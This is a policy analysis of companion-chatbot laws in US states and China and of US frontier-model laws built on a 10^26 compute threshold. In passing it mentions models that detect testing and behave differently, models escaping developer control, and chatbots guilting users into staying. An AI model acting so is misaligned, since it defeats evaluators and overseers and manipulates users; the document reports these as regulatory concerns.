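
The draft's guidance on reasonable measures focuses on testing, monitoring and fixing problems promptly. Operators would test whether their chatbots claim to be human, encourage secrecy or withdrawal from parents, claim a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor, or claim that only they can understand the child. They would also check whether the chatbots use guilt or loneliness to prolong a conversation, for example by saying "I'll be so sad if you go". As in California, one bad answer would not necessarily break the law.

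Supporters and critics disagree about how demanding the feasibility standard is. Healthier Colorado (2026), which backed the bill, said the standard depends only on whether a system can do something, regardless of cost. Parents quoted in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) consider both standards too weak and want a stronger law in 2027. The draft does not settle the matter, because it lists cost as a factor for age checks but not for either standard, and both lists of factors are open-ended.

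Companies may have little time between the release of the final rules and the date they must comply. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the chatbot law does not require rules, but the office wanted to make companies' obligations clear. The office published a revised draft on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that obligations under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

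Other business groups also complained about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer and children's groups in asking for stronger rules. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a final version. Tobey and colleagues expect that regulators and courts elsewhere may consult Colorado's final rules, because other states with companion laws have no comparable guidance.

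### Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) places Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest of three groups of state laws. Their laws cover public services that primarily simulate human conversation, including those not designed as companions.

Nebraska enacted its Conversational AI Safety Act as part of LB 525 on April 14, 2026. Idaho's SB 1297 closely follows Nebraska's act, and both laws take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Iowa's law also takes effect in 2027.

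Lawyers disagree about whether Connecticut belongs in this group. Tobey and colleagues include it, and say all five states' laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Eichen and Leong list Connecticut among the states with chatbot laws but leave it out of the broadest group. The disagreement matters because Connecticut's restrictions are much stricter than Colorado's.

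### Connecticut's ban on foreseeable harm

Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut's list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists. It includes "offering mental health services", with tightly defined exceptions.

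Connecticut's standard is close to the one in California's vetoed AB 1064 but may be slightly easier to meet. A company could argue that a harmful answer is not *reasonably* foreseeable if a teenager can get it only through hours of deliberate manipulation. But such an answer is foreseeable for any popular chatbot if it appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, and the ban depends on what the bot can do, regardless of how often it does it.

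The standard also makes testing legally risky. Suppose a company runs 50,000 simulated conversations with teenagers and finds twelve in which its chatbot encourages secrecy from parents. In Colorado, the test would help to show that the company took reasonable measures, provided it then dealt with the problem. In Connecticut, the same test would be evidence that the company could foresee the harm. The company could fix those twelve cases, but it would struggle to prove that the chatbot could no longer encourage such secrecy. A company that tested less would have fewer damaging documents, but it would not necessarily be safer in court, since a judge could still find the harm foreseeable.

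If Connecticut's definition covers general assistants, the item on mental health services could be a serious problem for ChatGPT. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, so it can hardly claim it did not foresee conversations about mental health. It could still argue that comforting a 16-year-old after a breakup is not a mental health "service", much as it could in Illinois. If that argument failed, the safest response would be to exclude minors in Connecticut altogether.

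### Covering only services with a million users

Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083 instead set a threshold of one million monthly active users. This would exempt the clothing shop unless it had that many users, and nobody would have to decide whether Bella's conversations were narrow.

Neither Utah's HB 286 nor Nebraska's LB 1083 appears to have become law. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), last updated on March 18, 2026, includes neither in its list of bills that had passed at least one chamber. Utah's legislature had finished its regular session earlier that month, and Nebraska enacted the much broader LB 525 a month after the update.

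The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a chatbot could harm, but a poor guide to the risk for each of them. A companion app with 900,000 devoted users would fall below the threshold, while a homework tutor with 1.1 million could exceed it. The threshold also gives companies a reason to divide their products. The company behind the virtual boyfriend could release five apps with different characters, all running on the same model, and attract 300,000 users to each:

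5 × 300,000 = 1,500,000 users.

If a law counted each app separately, none would reach one million. Legislators could prevent this by adding together all the services that a company and its affiliates operate. A developer that licensed the same character to many unrelated small operators would be harder to deal with.

Colorado's draft rules would require operators to state in their annual reports which of five size bands they belong to, from fewer than 500,000 monthly active users to more than 10 million. The bands would help officials interpret the number of crisis referrals. They would not affect which apps the law covers, so splitting an app would not remove any part of it from the law.

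### The GUARD Act and the return to intent

The federal GUARD Act, S 3062, would keep the companion category that Colorado largely abandoned. The version that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors.

The bill identifies companions by what a developer designs or markets them to do. It would leave Bella out, because the shop designed and marketed it to sell clothes. ChatGPT would probably count as a chatbot under the bill's broader definition but not as a companion. A 15-year-old could therefore lose access to a virtual boyfriend but still ask ChatGPT to play the same character.

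A company could also try to change the evidence of its intent by advertising the boyfriend as a "creative writing partner" and deleting the word "relationship" from its website, much as Earkick relabelled its panda chatbot. The bill covers design as well as marketing, so new advertising alone should not be enough. Prosecutors could point to instructions for the model to declare its love, or to internal messages about keeping users attached. Intent would be harder to prove if the company offered a general model with a good memory and a warm manner, and let users create the boyfriend themselves.

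In September 2026, Tobey and colleagues wrote that Congress was still considering several proposals on AI and chatbots. Any bill Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the GUARD Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

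## China's rules on human-like AI services

China has national rules on companion chatbots, called the Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like AI Interactive Services. The US Congress has so far only debated such rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on December 27, 2025, and issued the final text with four other government bodies on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15.

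### From the draft to the final definition

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) first proposed rules covering any AI product that simulates human personality, thinking and communication, interacts emotionally with people, and serves the public in mainland China. The law firm Mayer Brown's English summary (2026) joined the first two conditions with "and/or", but the Chinese text reads more naturally as requiring both. Jia and Long (2026), in *Quick Comments on the Draft Interim Measures*, noted that the definition depended on "emotional interaction", a term that might need clarifying. Under a broad reading, the definition could have covered a delivery company's bot that apologises warmly for a lost parcel.

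The final text is narrower than the draft. It covers services that "simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles" to provide "continuous emotional interaction", including emotional care, companionship and support (English wording from Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The table compares the draft with the final text, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa Partners' *Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

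| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction |
| Named exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistance, education and research, if they involve no continuous emotional interaction |
| User who threatens suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help or takes other necessary measures, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
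| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual relatives or partners; guardian must consent to other human-like services for under-14s |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |

The new exclusions probably change less than they seem to. A homework tutor is excluded only if it involves no continuous emotional interaction, and without such interaction it would not meet the definition anyway. A company therefore cannot exempt a virtual boyfriend by calling it a study assistant. New York's 2025 law, by contrast, excludes a tool "primarily designed and marketed" for research, whatever else it does.

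The requirement to serve the public excludes more chatbots than the requirement to simulate a personality, which most chatbots probably meet because they have a name and a conversational manner. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft did not apply to a company's internal tools or to products for users overseas. Jia and Long thought it could apply to a foreign company that serves people in China.

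Most disputes will probably be about the word "continuous", which the text does not define. It could mean a relationship that lasts for weeks or a single long conversation. The virtual boyfriend would still be covered if it stopped asking unprompted questions. If its memory of the user were erased every night, the company could argue that the interaction was no longer continuous, although a regulator might reply that three hours of affectionate conversation every evening still qualifies.

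Describing a product in softer terms probably does not exempt it from the rules either. The robot maker UBTECH sells humanoid companions starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,700). It told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that they offer companionship and are "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner" (Feng, 2026, *How Human-like Interactive Services Are Changing*). But the rules' definition explicitly includes companionship, and UBTECH says it treats the rules as its minimum standard.

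### Are Doubao and DeepSeek covered?

General assistants such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, arguably fall outside the rules, because the exclusions name the things people mostly use them for. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that tools for looking things up or writing documents were never within scope. Zhang Ying (2026), in *From "Function Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, suggests asking whether the core of a service is to build and maintain an emotional relationship. By that test, both assistants are probably outside the rules.

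But the definition does not mention a service's main purpose. Another article of the Measures requires a security assessment when a provider adds functions for human-like interaction, which suggests the rules can cover one part of a larger product. Doubao, for example, used to let people create characters with a chosen name, personality and voice. It would make sense to treat those characters as covered and help with spreadsheets as not, much as US medical device law treats each function of an app separately.

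This approach is hard to apply when someone tells the ordinary Doubao assistant about their breakup every evening for a month, and it remembers and consoles them. The assistant is then arguably providing continuous emotional support, although ByteDance offers it as a general-purpose assistant. Zhang Ying calls this kind of change "function drift" and asks whether a boundary based on the type of service can work when general assistants such as ChatGPT also cause dependence.

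Official explanations have not settled whether the rules cover general assistants. In remarks quoted in *Farewell to "Cyber Lovers"?* (Cheng, 2026), a CAC official described the promise of human-like services in childcare and care for older people, and their risks to minors and to users' lives and health, but did not address this question.

### What providers must do

Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, and must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. They must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contact, or flatter users into a dependence that damages their real relationships.

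Under China's rules, if a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, or they face a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact, so it has to ask for a contact when people register. New York's and California's 2025 laws instead require a referral to a crisis service. Calling a relative may bring help faster, but adults who expect the app to do this may not mention suicide.

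The final text also drops the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation. Small companies would have struggled to staff this day and night, but without it, a user in danger may receive only chatbot replies while the provider tries to reach a relative.

**Minors.** The ban on virtual relatives and partners applies to everyone under 18, even if their parents consent. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and reminders about real life. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

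Users can copy or delete their chat histories, and providers generally need consent to share them. The requirement for consent to train on chats now covers only sensitive personal information, which makes it harder to apply because conversations with a companion mix health, sex and family matters with small talk. A careful provider might still seek consent for all of them.

Some of the rules have little to do with companionship. Like other online services in China, companion services may not produce content that incites subversion or goes against "core socialist values". Therapy bots must also follow the health authorities' rules.

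If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can suspend a service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Suspension is the only one of these penalties that seriously threatens a company the size of ByteDance.

### The user thresholds

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator once it has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also do so when it launches a human-like service, adds related functions, makes a major change through new technology, or faces risks to national security or the public interest.

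The rules apply to services with any number of users, whereas Utah's HB 286 would have used a threshold to decide which services it covered. The operator of a companion app with 5,000 users has the same duties on crises, minors and reminders as the operator of one with five million, and must assess the app at launch. The operator apparently has to assess it again when it reaches 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must examine users' ages, how long they use the app and how well it identifies people in a crisis. A problem that affects one user in 10,000 might not appear among the first 5,000 users but would probably appear among 100,000.

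Companies could avoid a threshold like Utah's by splitting a product into smaller apps, but in China each app would still need an assessment at launch. App stores must check these assessments and act against apps that break the rules, so regulators do not have to find every small companion app themselves.

How to count users is less clear when companionship is one feature of a general assistant. If every Doubao user counts, a new virtual-friend feature would exceed the threshold on its first day, even if only 2,000 people tried it. Tian Feng, a technology researcher interviewed by Southern Metropolis Daily, said that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen easily reach the threshold. He thought this would make their operators responsible for reviewing a practically unlimited number of user-created characters.

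### Registration of generative AI

An assistant that falls outside the companion category is still regulated in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. *An Overview of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces these requirements through several sets of rules since 2022.

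Doubao and DeepSeek therefore face much the same registration system whether or not anyone uses them for companionship. A company gains less by keeping its chatbot outside the definition of a human-like service than it would in New York before 2027, where a chatbot outside the 2025 definition is exempt from all the companion law's duties. But users would still lose the protections found only in China's 2026 rules, such as the two-hour reminder and the ban on virtual partners for minors.

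### How companies responded

Tencent removed custom characters from its assistant Yuanbao in June 2026, and the companies behind Doubao and Qwen said they would do the same by July 15, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Science and Technology Daily's *Human-like AI Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (2026) quotes Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University, who linked the removals to the characters' long-term memory and assigned roles, which together can produce continuous emotional interaction.

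Zhang Linghan explained that the platforms feared "mixed use", in which a character built as a tool gradually turns into a companion. They could not check every character, so they closed the feature. Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app where they could create new characters. Maoxiang is much easier to classify as a companion service than Doubao is, so this is mostly not evasion. But it leaves open what happens when people keep confiding in the ordinary assistant.

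The companies also removed products that the rules probably did not cover. These included characters for language learning and for writing scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), which cites the news outlet Caixin. This looks like scope creep, caused less by the rules' wording than by the cost of sorting millions of characters. But the companies may also have wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial value, an industry observer told Ma and Zhang in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026).

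One woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to the Associated Press article *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Another woman had used a copy of her boyfriend's voice to recreate him after he died in a car accident in June. Doubao announced the shutdown four days after she finished, and she told China Newsweek that it felt like losing him again (*"Borderline" Content Ends Overnight*, 2026). Both women were adults, and the rules did not forbid either relationship.

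### Enforcement

Regulators began acting before the rules took effect. After Southern Metropolis Daily found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores in May. Another app, Zhumengdao, added identity checks for adults. By July, Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters, according to Tian. After July 15, the newspaper still found sexualised characters on a third app, including a 16-year-old.

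The CAC made vulgar AI characters one target of a national campaign in July, and the campaign's second phase also targeted harm to minors, as People's Daily Online's *Second Phase of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026) reported in September.

None of the ten enforcement cases in Xinhuanet's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Recent Enforcement Cases* (2026) cites the rules on human-like services. Two concern chatbots whose operators had skipped security assessments required by the general rules. Regulators took one chatbot offline because it also failed to label AI content, and warned the operator of the other. By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a fine under the new rules, so their effect so far has come mainly from companies' own decisions and from measures regulators could probably have taken without them.

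### Support and criticism

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey doesn't show that chatbots caused this, since lonely children may be more drawn to them. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, argued that the rules would push companies to compete by making healthier products instead of by keeping users talking longer.

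Phoebe Zhang objected in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that the rules address misuse only superficially, and urged policymakers to support people who seek social comfort (*China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, 2026). Some companies warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

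Zhang Linghan considers the vague thresholds for intervention the hardest part of the rules. No measurable standard defines when a chatbot is encouraging addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. A provider may alarm a family over a sad song lyric if it intervenes too early, or fail to prevent a suicide if it waits too long. *New Rules on Human-like AI Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026) reports that Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said more detailed supervision and technical standards still had to follow.

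Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interactive Services*, also criticise the definition. They want it to combine a general description with a list of covered services, and they want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, since the rules single out mainly the young and the old. That would help a depressed 35-year-old whom the current categories miss, but the provider would have to infer users' mental health from private conversations, and so collect more of the sensitive data that the rules are meant to protect.

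## Frontier model laws and the compute threshold

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier model law. All three cover developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever people use it for. Companion laws, by contrast, apply regardless of how powerful the underlying model is.

### Estimating training compute

A standard approximation gives a model's training compute from two numbers:

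C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

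Meta's Llama 3 family includes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and one with 405 billion, trained on 15.6 trillion:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The threshold of 10^26 is about 139 times the first figure and 2.6 times the second, so neither model is a frontier model under the three state laws. The larger one was still among the best openly available models when Meta released it in 2024.

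For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high. Outsiders often have to guess both N and D because many leading developers no longer publish them.

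### The executive order and SB 1047

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order is no longer in force, and none of the state laws has a separate threshold for biology.

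California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have used the reporting threshold to trigger much heavier duties. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's threshold mirrored Biden's, and contrasted the bill with a Colorado measure that regulated AI by business sector or application.

The bill reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill had no revenue test.

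Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

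The point about small models has held up. The point about deployment is weaker, at least for the disasters the bill addressed. The same model that drafts cover letters in an office may be able to help a terrorist, and a thief who copies it can use it for anything. A rule that applied only in high-risk settings would take effect too late to prevent the theft.

### Three state laws with the same threshold

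Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that legislators dropped the $100 million cost test, so the trigger is, if anything, broader than the one Newsom rejected. But they made the duties much lighter. Most of the law is about transparency, so covering a harmless model burdens its developer far less than it would have under SB 1047.

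New York's RAISE Act became nearly the same as California's law only after it was amended. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version legislators passed in 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the text with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is modelled on California's law.

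Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The state House had passed it 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the other two laws and the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
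| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Model trigger | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
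| Harm | Mass casualties; $500 million in damage from some causes; comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

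The three enacted laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table in one of three ways:

- by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
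- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, one whose combined revenue with its affiliates passes the revenue test, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model's parameters and manages the risks of using the model internally. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

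The duties on smaller developers are weak because the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. Those penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never published its transparency report would break the law in both states, but would not face these penalties.

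New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

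*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

### How frontier laws miss companion harms

The frontier laws do not apply if the virtual boyfriend runs on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or even the one with 405 billion, because both are below the compute threshold.

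The result hardly changes if the company rents a frontier model instead. The law then covers the model's developer, but the harm still falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If the boyfriend encourages a user's suicide, one person dies, and sixty such suicides over a year would probably count as sixty incidents. The harm also fits none of the three routes. Encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California, and the list mentions only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

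Developers' duty to report "critical safety incidents" might apply, because these include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI loses control of ChatGPT when the chatbot coaches a teenager in self-harm despite its safety training. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that acts against its developer's commands, and even if the argument succeeded, OpenAI would only have to file a report.

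Legislators left these gaps deliberately. SB 53's findings refer to risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to sparing smaller companies, and California and New York have separate laws for companion chatbots. The gaps are a problem mainly if the public assumes that an "AI safety" law covers a child's chatbot.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so they know early whether a rule will apply. The calculation costs little, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. The threshold is also hard to evade, because training with less compute usually produces a worse model.

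Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, but not to determine which safety measures a model needs. SB 53 follows this design fairly closely. Whether the law covers a model depends on compute, and a large developer then uses its own tests to decide how to handle each covered model.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra compute, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, preferred thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines several measures of risk.

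Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's premises. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. By the formula above, that run used about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek reported that the distilled model with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

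Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and ability. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much compute on the answer as one that writes 500. This can make it much better at hard problems, but its training compute stays the same. A better model can also take less compute to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

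Efficiency gains add up quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require an eighth as much two years later:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25.

A developer could then build a model with the same dangerous ability and stay far below the threshold.

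The threshold also catches more models each year, because companies keep training larger ones. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 may be ordinary by the standards of 2030. This is scope creep, although the revenue test will keep the heavier duties away from small companies. SB 1047's cost test would have had the opposite effect, excluding more models as the price of compute fell. If that price halved, a training run that once cost $120 million would cost $60 million, and the model would no longer be covered.

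A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find the companies at the frontier in a given year, which is most of what Heim and Koessler wanted from it, but a poor way to track a particular danger. California's legislators seem to have understood this. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need new legislation. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change the threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

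### Splitting and distilling training runs

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Neither stage reaches 10^26, but all three laws count them together:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26.

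The outcome is less certain if a different company carries out the second stage. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so. This wording prevents a good deal of scope creep by protecting a start-up that buys or downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly. But it also gives two cooperating companies a way to avoid the law. New York and Illinois partly close this loophole by defining "person" to include a group "acting in concert". SB 1047 had the same definition, but SB 53's own list of definitions does not include it. SB 53 combines affiliates only when it measures revenue.

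A company could also train three specialist models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and offer them through one chat window. The total would be 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but the laws apply the threshold to each model separately, so none of the three would count as a frontier model.

Distillation is a larger gap. If a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train an 8-billion-parameter student, training the student might take 7 × 10^23 operations. The laws count the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A student trained from scratch on another model's answers is arguably a new model, and no provision adds the teacher's compute to its total. The developer would still have duties for the teacher but would not have to publish a transparency report on the student.

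An outside company that collected the answers through an ordinary account would have no duties. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure for V3. The clause could have missed some small distilled models that cost less, but it covered many models that the present laws do not. Legislators dropped it when they aligned the act with California's law.

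How much of this is definitional evasion depends on the motive. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run. The leading companies also have little reason to avoid the threshold, since they already exceed it and the duties are small compared with the advantage of a stronger model. The incentive to stay below it would grow if a future law revived SB 1047's ban on release.

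### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Laws could replace the compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. Evaluators might check whether a model helps people without scientific training plan the production of a pathogen, or whether it can break into a realistic computer network without human help. The law would then cover a distilled model that showed such abilities, however little compute it had used, but not a huge model with no dangerous skills.

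Under its own safety policy, Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of test results, not a compute figure. The tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction.

Tested capability has serious drawbacks as the trigger for a law. A developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then a thief could already steal the model. The result also depends on the evaluators' skill, because a model may fail a task when given a simple prompt but succeed with better tools or more time to reason. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A developer that runs its own tests also has an interest in a low score.

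Running months of biosecurity tests on every small model that a student uploads would be wasteful, so a testing regime still needs a quick first filter to decide which models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate. A lower compute threshold for testing, combined with a rule for distilled models, would cover more of the cases that worry Hooker. It would also cover more harmless models, but their developers would only have to pay for the tests.

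### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed making the company the target of regulation. A company could be covered based on how much it spends on AI research and development. Its duties would then concern its activities as a whole, much as financial regulators supervise a bank and not just its individual loans.

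Their main argument is that many of the risks come from a company's wider activities rather than from a single finished model. A company may use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, store the parameters of several models on one network, or discover a training method that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A spending trigger is also harder to avoid by technical means, because a company that splits a training run, distils its best model or moves compute from training to reasoning still spends the money. Small companies would not have to calculate their FLOP to find out whether the law applied.

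The approach assumes that danger comes mainly from companies that spend a lot. That is plausible for new capabilities, which usually appear first at the laboratories that spend the most, but not for older capabilities that have become cheap. The law would not cover a small team that distils a dangerous model, or a small companion app.

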